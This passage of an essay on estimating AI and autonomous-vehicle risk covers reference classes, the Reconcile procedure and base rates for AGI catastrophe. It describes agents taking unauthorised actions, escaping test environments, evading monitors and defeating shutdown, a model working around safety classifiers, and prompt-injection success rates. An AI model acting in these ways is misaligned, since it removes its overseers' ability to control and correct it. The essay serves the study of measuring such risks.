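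Franklin also doubted that having few parameters is what makes a model predict well. He described an alternative, *cross-validation*, which leaves out part of the data and checks how well the rest predicts it. Each row of the next table gives two forecasts of one city's crashes based on the other three cities, the first using their crashes per mile and the second using the ratio of their crash rate to the human rate.

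| City left out | Actual crashes | Forecast from crashes per mile | Forecast from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 43 | 70 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 18 | 10 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Crashes per mile gave the closer forecast in every city. That agrees with Waymo's later injury data, which also favoured carrying the raw rate over to a new city. But this is based on only four comparisons, and the two methods were almost equally accurate in Los Angeles and Austin.

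### Calibration within groups

A forecast can be right in total and wrong for a group that someone cares about, as Waymo's overall rate was for Austin. Roth and Tolbert therefore ask whether a predictor matches the record within each reference class. They call a predictor ε-*consistent* with a class *S* when

|average prediction in *S* − observed frequency in *S*| ≤ ε

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term *multicalibrated* for a predictor that meets this condition for every class in a chosen collection. The classes may overlap, so a single predictor can match the record for Waymo miles, Austin miles and night-time miles at once. Multicalibration requires checking only the chosen classes, whereas Salmon's homogeneity would require checking every possible way of dividing a class, which no finite record allows.

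An analyst with enough data can satisfy any such list. She checks the classes one by one, and when the average prediction in a class is wrong, she shifts every prediction in that class by the size of the error. Each shift reduces the predictor's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. The amount of data she needs depends mainly on ε and on how common the rarest class is.

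Two multicalibrated predictors can still disagree about many cases. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a medical example in which doctors use three established scores to estimate the risk of heart disease, and aspirin helps only patients at high risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Roth and Tolbert cite similar disagreements between equally accurate neural networks as strong evidence against Buchholz's claim that neural networks can sometimes overcome the reference class problem.

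### Reconciling two predictors

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a procedure, Reconcile, that turns such disagreements into a test. If two predictors give different probabilities for a large group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong about the group's average, and the recorded outcomes can show which.

1. Choose a tolerance ε, and find all the cases where the two predictions differ by more than ε.
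2. Separate the cases where the first predictor is higher from those where the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare both average predictions with the observed frequency.
4. Find the predictor and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups. Shift that predictor's values in that group until their average is correct.
5. Repeat until the two predictors differ by more than ε in only a small share of cases.

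The following numbers are invented. A developer has records of 10,000 agent runs and wants to predict unauthorised actions. Predictor A uses the failure rate for the type of task, and predictor B uses the failure rate for the type of connection.

| Type of run | Runs | Observed rate | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security task, open connection | 1,000 | 15% | 6% | 7.5% |
| Security task, no connection | 3,000 | 3% | 6% | 2% |
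| Office task, open connection | 3,000 | 5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Office task, no connection | 3,000 | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Each predictor is perfectly calibrated on its own classes. For example, security tasks failed 6% of the time overall, and runs with an open connection failed 7.5% of the time. If predictions within three percentage points of each other count as agreement, the predictors disagree about the two middle rows, which contain 60% of the runs.

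A's prediction is higher than B's for security tasks with no connection. The observed rate there is 3%, so A is off by three points and B by one. B's prediction is higher for office tasks with an open connection, where the observed rate is 5%, so A is off by two points and B by 2.5. The two groups are equally large, so the developer corrects the largest error by lowering A's prediction for security tasks with no connection from 6% to 3%. This reduces A's average squared error by 0.00027, which is the group's share of the runs times the square of the shift (0.3 × 0.03²).

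The predictors now disagree only about office tasks with an open connection. B has the larger error there, so the second round lowers its prediction from 7.5% to 5%. After that, no two predictions differ by more than three percentage points, and the procedure stops.

The procedure never examined the most dangerous runs, which were security tasks with an open connection. These failed 15% of the time, but A predicts 6% and B 7.5%, which is close enough to count as agreement. Roth and colleagues are clear that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. Each correction makes a predictor more accurate, but the corrections stop once the predictors agree, even if both are wrong.

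There are two ways to find the missed group. One is to recheck the original classes after every correction. A's average prediction for all security tasks has fallen to 3.75%, but the observed rate is 6%, so some of its predictions for those tasks are still too low. The other is for someone to propose a third predictor. An engineer who suspects that security tasks and open connections are a dangerous combination could predict 15% for those runs. That would be far from what A and B predict, and the recorded outcomes would support the engineer. This second method works only if someone thinks of the right combination to test.

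### Many predictions and one

Roth and Tolbert distinguish the *individual* reference class problem, which Venn described, from the problem *at scale*, which would arise if two predictors matched the record equally well but disagreed about a large share of cases. They claim that Reconcile solves only the problem at scale. When two predictors disagree that widely, the cases they disagree on include a class where at least one of them fails to match the record.

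No amount of data can establish the true probability of a single event. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began, and the chance of rain is 100% on those days and 0% on the rest. The weather records would look the same in both worlds.

They also consider a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two predictors still disagree after reconciliation. The procedure gives him no information about his own probability. But it ensures that few people are in his position, so an institution can treat them differently, for instance by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

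In a safety setting, the favourable prediction would usually be the wrong one to use, because the people at risk aren't the ones asking for approval. A developer could use the more pessimistic prediction for disputed cases, or have a person review those runs. This is practical when disputed cases are rare and little is lost by handling each one this way. It helps less when the disputed case is the decision to release a model, which the developer makes once for everybody.

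The official in Austin also has a problem like Kasey's. Austin accounts for only 1.1% of Waymo's miles in the IIHS data, so two predictors could give the same predictions for 98% of the miles and different ones for every mile in her city. Chang and colleagues go further than Roth and Tolbert's later paper and present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem, because the analyst reconciles predictions instead of choosing a class. Roth and Tolbert's narrower claim seems right, since the official in Austin still has no better number.

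### Why rare failures weaken the method

Roth and Tolbert give an example of how much data Reconcile needs. To make two predictors agree within five percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, their formula gives about 34,000 samples:

√*E* × ln(1/δ) ÷ ε^3.5

Here *E* is the larger of the two starting squared errors, 0.1 in the example. Both ε and the permitted chance of failure, δ, are 0.05. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the requirement grows but not the exact count. The requirement doesn't depend on how much detail the predictors use about each case.

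For rare failures, however, a tolerance of five percentage points is too large to be useful. One predictor might estimate the probability of failure at one in 100, while another estimates it at one in a million. Reconcile would treat these estimates as agreeing and change nothing, because they differ by less than five points, even though one is 10,000 times the other.

The tolerance therefore has to be smaller than the failure rates. If those are about one in 1,000, ε could be half that, 0.0005. The starting squared error is then only about 0.001, which reduces the number of samples needed, but dividing by ε^3.5 increases it far more, and the formula now gives about 34 billion. This is more than most people need, because the same ε also requires the predictors to agree on all but 0.05% of cases.

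A single comparison needs much less. Suppose two predictors disagree about 5% of runs, and one gives those runs twice the failure rate of the other. The record has to show which is right, with about a 5% chance of error either way. If the lower rate implies μ failures in the disputed runs, the higher one implies 2μ. The gap between them has to exceed the variation that chance would produce in both counts:

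μ = 1.645 × (√μ + √(2μ)), so μ ≈ 16

The record therefore has to include enough disputed runs to produce about 16 failures at the lower rate. Since disputed runs are 5% of all runs, the full record has to contain 20 times as many runs as the disputed set.

| Lower failure rate | Disputed runs needed | Total runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160,000 | 3.2 million |
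| 1 in 1,000,000 | 16 million | 320 million |

This is enough for one round and one disagreement. Choosing new groups after looking at the data requires more, as does a smaller difference between the predictors.

By the same calculation, it would take about 12.5 million miles of driving in Austin to distinguish Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles from a rate twice as high. The IIHS data cover 0.555 million miles. Waymo has since driven more than 12.5 million miles there, but the official had to choose a rate before then.

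## Failures that have never happened

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there are no cases from which to calculate a base rate. When a reference class has plenty of exposure and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate, but the bound only applies to future cases that resemble that exposure. Years of chatbot use without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about a system with capabilities that chatbots lack. Every candidate reference class is an analogy, because an analyst who wants a base rate has to use the rate of another kind of event.

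### Borrowed base rates

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes of this sort for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes people at virtually any cognitive task. Its aim is to find priors for the chance that such a system would drive humanity extinct and for the share of humanity's resources it would come to control.

Freitas-Groff gave most weight to the arrival of a species far more capable than those around it. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans appeared. Applied directly, that rate would give humanity a 50% chance of extinction if a much cleverer species arrived. But gorillas and chimpanzees are clever too, and as far as he knows they have caused no extinctions. Averaged over the eight species of great ape, the rate falls to 6.25% per species, and over all 450 or so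 primates it falls to 0.11%. The same historical episode thus gives three rates, and the highest is 450 times the lowest.

The same class includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place even if they aren't especially clever. On islands, each introduced predatory mammal raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

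Freitas-Groff weighted estimates equally by default, gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another, and occasionally adjusted by intuition. Repetition was a problem because 14 of his 17 extinction estimates for this class come from four figures about humans. To convert a record thousands of years long into a risk over fifty years, he put half the weight on the assumption that AI would compress the human record into that time, and half on the assumption that AI would move at a biological pace and have almost no effect by then.

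The table shows most of his fifty-year results.

| Class | Quantity | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly superintelligent species | Share of other species made extinct | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Newly superintelligent species | Share of resources controlled | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological war | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
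| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 20% | 29.4% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.0718% | 0.139% |

Some of these figures can't be right, because the highest single estimate for AI systems so far is 0.104% and an average can't exceed the highest number in it. The document also gives 8.24% and 0.907% elsewhere for the first row, without explaining the difference. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and offers the results as a starting point.

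Across all the extinction classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%. The width of his headline range for the mean, "~0.03%-4%", therefore comes almost entirely from the choice between these two ways of averaging.

### Why the averages differ so much

The arithmetic mean multiplies each estimate *p*ᵢ by its weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean works on odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and multiplies them instead:

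combined odds = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)]^*w*₁ × [*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)]^*w*₂ × …

With equal weights, the three megafauna figures of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% have an arithmetic mean of 18.8%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting back to a probability gives 4.0%. If the smallest figure were a thousand times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be 18.8%, but the geometric result would drop to 0.4%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while the geometric mean depends on the order of magnitude of every estimate.

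The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means therefore depends on how widely the estimates are spread. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the arithmetic mean of small probabilities is about e^(σ²/2) times the geometric mean. The two means differ by a factor of 13 for the share of species made extinct, which corresponds to a typical spread of about tenfold either way, and by a factor of 425 for the share of resources, which corresponds to about 32-fold. The resource estimates are more scattered because they include such different measures. For example, humans use half of all land, but humans and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of the world's biomass. Freitas-Groff also divided these figures by the numbers of ape and primate species.

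A very small estimate can also be a mistake. His lowest figure for the share of resources over fifty years is about a thousand times smaller than his lowest for ten years, although the longer period should give the larger share. An error like that hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but it lowers the geometric mean. A zero is worse, because it makes the geometric mean zero. He replaced each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate, so the geometric mean depends partly on that choice.

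### Which average to use

The arithmetic mean is correct if the weights are probabilities that each class is the right analogy. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that AI would be to humans what humans were to megafauna, with a 50% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it is like an ordinary threat, with a 0.001% risk. Her total risk must be at least 5%, because 10% of 50% is 5%. The geometric mean of her odds gives 0.003%, which is inconsistent with those probabilities.

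The case for the geometric mean is that estimates of a rare risk tend to be wrong by some multiple. If two noisy methods estimate the same quantity as 10% and 0.1%, the truth may well be near 1%, while the arithmetic mean of about 5% depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. The geometric mean also handles new evidence well, because if a discovery makes the odds under every reference class ten times higher, their geometric mean becomes ten times higher too.

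With fixed weights, the arithmetic mean lacks this property. Evidence that raises the odds tenfold turns 10% and 0.1% into 53% and 1%, which average 27%. Applying the same evidence directly to the original average of 5% gives 35%. The two results match if the analyst also updates the weights. She should do so because the evidence supports the class that made it more likely.

The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for analogies, because megafauna and asteroids are rival answers to what kind of event AGI would be, not repeated measurements of one quantity. But the result then depends heavily on the weight given to the most alarming class. With equal weights, four undivided figures about humans would supply 82% of the arithmetic mean of the 17 extinction estimates. Freitas-Groff also set his weights partly to remove duplicates, which is different from judging how probable each analogy is.

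### A prior for something that hasn't occurred

Another approach uses the fact that a failure hasn't happened so far. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" in 2021. He built the method to forecast when AGI would arrive, but its mathematics applies to anything that hasn't happened yet.

Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of success on the next trial as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. ("Success" here means only that the event occurs.) The rule assumes a 50% chance on the first trial. Applied to AI research from 1956, when the field is usually held to have begun, it implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability* of 1 in *N*, which he chose using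 reference classes. The probability after *n* failures is then

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* is the number of "virtual successes". This is the beta formula from the section on blending, with *v* in place of *a* and no observed successes. A larger *v* makes the estimate respond more slowly to evidence. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), someone who starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures moves to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

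With *v* equal to 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* ÷ (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

An analyst also has to define a trial. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials, 91% with one-year trials and 83% with two-year trials. These differences are absurd, because nothing about the research has changed. Davidson instead sets the first-trial probability from the chance of success over a fixed period. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years, the first-trial probability is 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones, and both give a 5.3% chance of AGI in the first ten years.

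The remedy doesn't cover definitions that measure different kinds of effort. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 shows this.

1. **Trials are calendar years.** The first-trial probability is 1 in 300. There were 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 to go, so the answer is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.
2. **Trials are 1% increases in all the research done so far.** Davidson assumed that the total typically grows by 4.3% a year, which makes 4.2 trials a year. To match the calendar-year prior at that pace, *N* has to be about 1,266. But he put the growth of AI research at 11% a year, or 10.5 trials. That makes 671 failures by 2020 and 168 trials to come, and the answer rises to 8%.

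Defining trials by the computing power of the largest AI system gave him 15%, partly because he used a later starting date.

For a catastrophe, the choice of what counts as a trial could matter even more. Suppose ten years have passed without one and AI use doubles every year, so next year's use will roughly equal the total so far. Laplace's rule gives a risk of 8% for next year if each trial is a year, but about 50% if each trial is a small, fixed amount of use.

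A more realistic first-trial probability makes the estimate much less alarming, but it also leaves the data with little influence. If the starting probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten years without a failure lower it only to 1 in 1,010, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the analogies used to choose the 1 in 1,000. Davidson's analogies included both famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that scientific fields had set out to build. He thought all his arguments from them were fairly weak, and that others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

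The method also assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Davidson compared it with models in which several steps must happen in order, and after a few decades the results were within a factor of two of each other. This agreement is less reassuring for catastrophes, because early systems may have been incapable of causing one, in which case their clean record wasn't a series of trials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation similarly argued that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and that the method is useless.

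### The case against using these numbers

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a study in which people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. The worried group cited cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. Much of their disagreement was therefore about the reference class.

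Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments shouldn't use figures like these at all. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind". But they consider AI-caused extinction far closer to unique than even unusual political events. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

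Some researchers don't think expert judgement can make up for the lack of past cases. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. They argue that a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a guess can't provide.

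They also argue that a track record can't show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, like the one OpenAI used, and about a trillion with a squared-error score.

That result depends on giving the two forecasters different events, so that luck in the common events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones. Under the same assumptions, about 1,100 rare events would be enough to tell the forecasters apart with the logarithmic score. An insurer could find that many, so exaggeration of ordinary rare failures is detectable. The argument still holds for extinction, because nobody can assemble 1,100 comparable chances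 of it.

### Replies to the case against

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) answers that decision-makers often have only rough and contested probabilities, and must use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100, and there had been too few launches to settle the question. Price thinks that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who would set the risk aside, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI.

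The two positions partly concern different decisions. Price is setting a threshold for taking a risk seriously. He suggests, very crudely, that the acceptable level should be no higher than the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Even the lowest average in Freitas-Groff's table is 36 times that, so the risk exceeds the threshold whichever reference class is chosen. But the threshold is so low that a nearby supernova would also exceed it, at about 1 in a million over fifty years on figures that Freitas-Groff quotes. People can use it to justify researching a risk, but not to decide how to divide a budget.

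Costly measures need more. A safeguard is worth its cost *C* if it removes a fraction *r* of the risk *p* of a loss *L*, and

*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*)

If the safeguard would halve the risk and cost a thousandth of the loss, it is worth adopting only if *p* exceeds 0.2%. Freitas-Groff's overall means of 0.032% and 3.75% fall on either side of that threshold, so the decision depends on which mean is used. If the safeguard cost a hundred-thousandth of the loss, both means would support it, and a rough estimate could be enough.

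Price is less convincing when he answers the worry that his principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are very far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor think those probabilities have no basis.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. This seems right up to a point, since Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. They do have a consistent fallback, which is to prefer policies that would help across a range of risk levels and be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader replied that such policies should also be adequate if the risk is high.

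A broader objection is that if someone rejects every reference class by answering "AI is different", no historical record can count against their claim. People on both sides do this. Narayanan and Kapoor reject classes that suggest extinction, but in 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", which puts it in the same class as past technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) rejects that class, predicting that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes such comparisons moot.

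Some claims that AI is different can be tested, however. AI Futures Project's claim will have been wrong if no such loop has begun by 2035. The objection that calling AI different is a way to avoid evidence succeeds against a claim that makes no prediction anyone could check before the catastrophe itself.

Using normal technologies as the reference class wouldn't settle how risky AI is either. Manheim's *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) points out that the agricultural and industrial revolutions did immense harm, and that such harm can last for generations even if later ones gain. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It objects that people should be asking whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology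 did. Past technologies may be a poor class for predicting AI's worst effects, even if they are a good one for predicting how fast firms will adopt it.

### Using several outside views

An *outside view* is a forecast based on past cases instead of the details of the current one. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), David Manheim argues against looking for *the* outside view, because every reference class depends on a model of the world. One of his examples is estimating Kim Jong Un's life expectancy. A demographer would start with North Korean men of his age, whose life expectancy is 68. His relatives' ages at death give a range from 46, for his brother, to 82, for his grandfather. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi are a closer match, but that class contains only Kim. For AI, Manheim imagines an economist choosing over-hyped technologies as the reference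 class and another writer choosing the evolution of intelligence. He recommends consulting several models.

This is good advice against false confidence, but several readers complained that it doesn't explain which views to choose or how to weight them. Also, adding reference classes helps only if they bring new information. Freitas-Groff's fourteen estimates from the human record mostly repeat a few outside views.

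Manheim replied that the real answer is a causal model, not weights. If stock prices move roughly at random, the useful class is how much similar stocks fluctuate, not what they cost. A causal model can identify the features that matter, as engineers can for a car. But people dispute the causal model for an AI catastrophe, so the disagreement over classes becomes a disagreement over the model. Freitas-Groff gives a more modest reason for comparing classes: it shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

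### Separating evidence from ignorance

A probability of 1% may come from thousands of test runs or from an analogy with island birds. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes reporting the difference. He would still ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that the event won't.

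He explains the idea with a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our *Belief* in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who goes by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of sides we haven't seen.

For a catastrophe, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for it (*C*), the evidence against it (*N*) and her ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn takes the probability to be *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*). Because this probability leaves out *I*, an expert who reports almost no ignorance and one who reports almost total ignorance can both arrive at 25%.

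| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |

The last two rows are Lohn's illustration of how the worried and sceptical groups could assign probabilities that differ 250-fold while agreeing exactly on the evidence *for* a catastrophe. They would then disagree about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Nobody asked the two groups these questions, so we don't know whether the illustration describes them.

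The proposal takes little effort, and it would keep readers from mistaking a borrowed base rate for a measured one. Turning the three numbers back into a probability is harder. In the second row, Lohn's formula ignores what the expert doesn't know and gives 25%. Splitting that ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50%.

Combining experts' estimates is even harder. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 32%, higher than either expert's. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, one rule gives 4.2% and another 3%. These rules assume that the experts are independent. For people who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean. Applying the rules for independent evidence to Freitas-Groff's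 estimates would count the same evidence, the fate of the megafauna, several times.

Lohn admits that the new numbers may be no more accurate than probabilities, because they are also attempts to quantify the unknowable and experts have less practice with them. He values them mainly for communicating risk. A policymaker who hears "Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 99.7%" learns how little anyone knows, but still has to decide how much to spend.

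### Breaking the failure into steps

The most useful way to rely less on analogy is to split an unprecedented failure into steps, some of which have happened. Asteroid impacts are the model case. Nobody has recorded one that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from their sizes to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this calculation because it concerns a purely physical system, but they doubt that the method can be extended to AI.

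Biological war is an intermediate case. Freitas-Groff counted six attacks in 200 years, or 0.03 a year. He combined this with an estimate that a wartime attack has a 0.0087% chance of killing 8 billion people, which gives an annual chance of about 1 in 380,000. The exact interval for six events runs from 2.2 to 13.1, so the attack rate is known to within a factor of about six. Most of the uncertainty is in the 0.0087% estimate, which extrapolates a mathematical curve to a death toll that no attack has come near.

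For any three steps *A*, *B* and *C*, the correct formula is

P(all three) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

Suppose an AI agent could do serious damage only by breaking out of its test environment (*A*), evading a monitor (*B*) and defeating the attempt to shut it down (*C*). Separate tests can measure the overall rate of each failure. If each rate is 1%, multiplying them gives one in a million, but this is the chance of all three happening together only if the failures are independent. Showing directly that the rate is that low would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

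That product is right only if the steps are independent. Suppose a tenth of runs share a flaw, such as a weakness in the security software. In those runs each step independently has a 10% chance of happening, and in all other runs no step ever happens. Every step still has an overall rate of 1%, so testing each step separately would give the same results. But the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1³, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than the product. With five steps, it would be 10,000 times higher. A longer list of safeguards lowers the calculated risk, but it also adds places where a shared weakness can make the calculation wrong.

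Multiplying the rates can also give too high an estimate, for example if agents that break out tend to do so noisily and get caught. Without any information about dependence, three events with rates of 1% each could have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 1%.

Developers can measure some of the conditional probabilities directly. To find out how often a monitor misses an agent that has broken out, they can test the monitor on agents that have already broken out or that start the test outside their restrictions. The chained sampling of rare outputs described earlier works this way. Real incidents also provide evidence about these probabilities. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack, so a developer shouldn't treat the other agents in a group as independent safeguards against the first one to misbehave.

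Even if an analyst handles dependence perfectly, the product covers only one route to the failure, and routes that nobody has thought of add to the total probability. For a catastrophe, the last step also usually has no data. A developer might learn how often agents break out and how often monitors miss them, but would still have to use an analogy to estimate the probability that an escaped agent causes a disaster on the scale that Freitas-Groff considered. If the candidate analogies give probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, the final estimates will too, however precisely the developer measures the earlier steps.

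## Stating one figure in a safety report

Most safety reports put one figure in the summary, and many readers remember only that figure. For Austin, the blended estimate of Waymo's crash rate is 0.46 times the human rate, and the top of its 95% range is 0.97 times. Both figures come from the same calculation and the same two Austin crashes, but readers can reach opposite decisions depending on which one the report gives.

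### Matching the figure to the decision

Suppose Austin pays a firm with human drivers to provide a million miles of late-night rides a year, and the official could give the contract to Waymo instead. Waymo would charge $100,000 a year more, and each crash costs the city $100,000 on average. Both dollar amounts are invented. Human drivers would have 3.48 crashes a year over that distance.

| Waymo rate ÷ human rate | Waymo crashes a year | Saving from fewer crashes | Net result of switching |
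|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (blended estimate) | 1.6 | $188,000 | Gain of $88,000 |
| 0.97 (top of the range) | 3.4 | $10,000 | Loss of $90,000 |

The official should use the blended estimate here. Every crash costs the same, so the expected cost is $100,000 times the expected number of crashes, and that number depends only on the mean of the possible rates. There is about a 12% chance that the true ratio is above 0.71 and switching loses money, but the mean already accounts for that. If she used the upper bound, she would turn down an expected gain of $88,000 a year.

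An upper bound is the right figure for showing that a system meets a limit. Suppose a city rule bans any service whose crash rate is above 3 per million miles. The blended estimate for Waymo is 1.6, but there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the rate is over the limit, *A* the cost of wrongly approving the service and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing it. Approval has the lower expected cost when

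*pA* < (1 − *p*)*R*, or *p* < *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

If wrongful approval is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, the official can accept a *p* of up to 10%, and Waymo qualifies. If she instead requires the top of the 95% range to be under the limit, she accepts a *p* of only 2.5%, which makes sense if wrongful approval is 39 times as bad. Waymo then fails, because the top of its range, 3.4 crashes per million miles, is over the limit.

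A rate ratio is useful for comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, but an ambulance service that wants to know how many crashes to expect would need the rates. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even though they compare much better with human drivers on injuries in San Francisco.

Answering some questions requires the whole distribution of possible rates. For example, the contract might pay a bonus for a year without a crash. If the rate is exactly 1.6 crashes a year, the chance of earning the bonus is 20%. Averaging that chance over all the rates in the gamma distribution for Austin gives (10.13 ÷ 13.61)^4.7, or 25%. This average is higher because a crash-free year is much more likely if the true rate is low.

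### What developers publish

Anthropic uses words rather than a number to describe the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Claude Mythos Preview. In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

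Developers also publish a *system card* describing how they tested each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) keeps the rating at "low", as does the company's card for Opus 5.5 from later that month.

These words are hard to check. In April, Anthropic reported that risk had increased but kept the label "very low", so the label must cover a range wide enough to hide changes that Anthropic itself considered real. Anthropic says it raised the rating in August because it had become less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. A reader who sees only the word can't tell whether the estimated probability rose or the evidence behind it weakened.

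A developer that calls the risk of such a catastrophe "low" could state what range of probabilities it means by that, and give its uncertainty separately. A percentage wouldn't necessarily be better than the word, since nobody has measured the rate of such catastrophes and the rates drawn from analogies differ by factors of hundreds.

Anthropic gives numbers for more ordinary failures. Its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is one output from the model. The card's summary gives this upper limit without the number of completions monitored. If Anthropic monitored 100 million, the limit would allow almost 10,000 cases.

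The card is more informative about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) |
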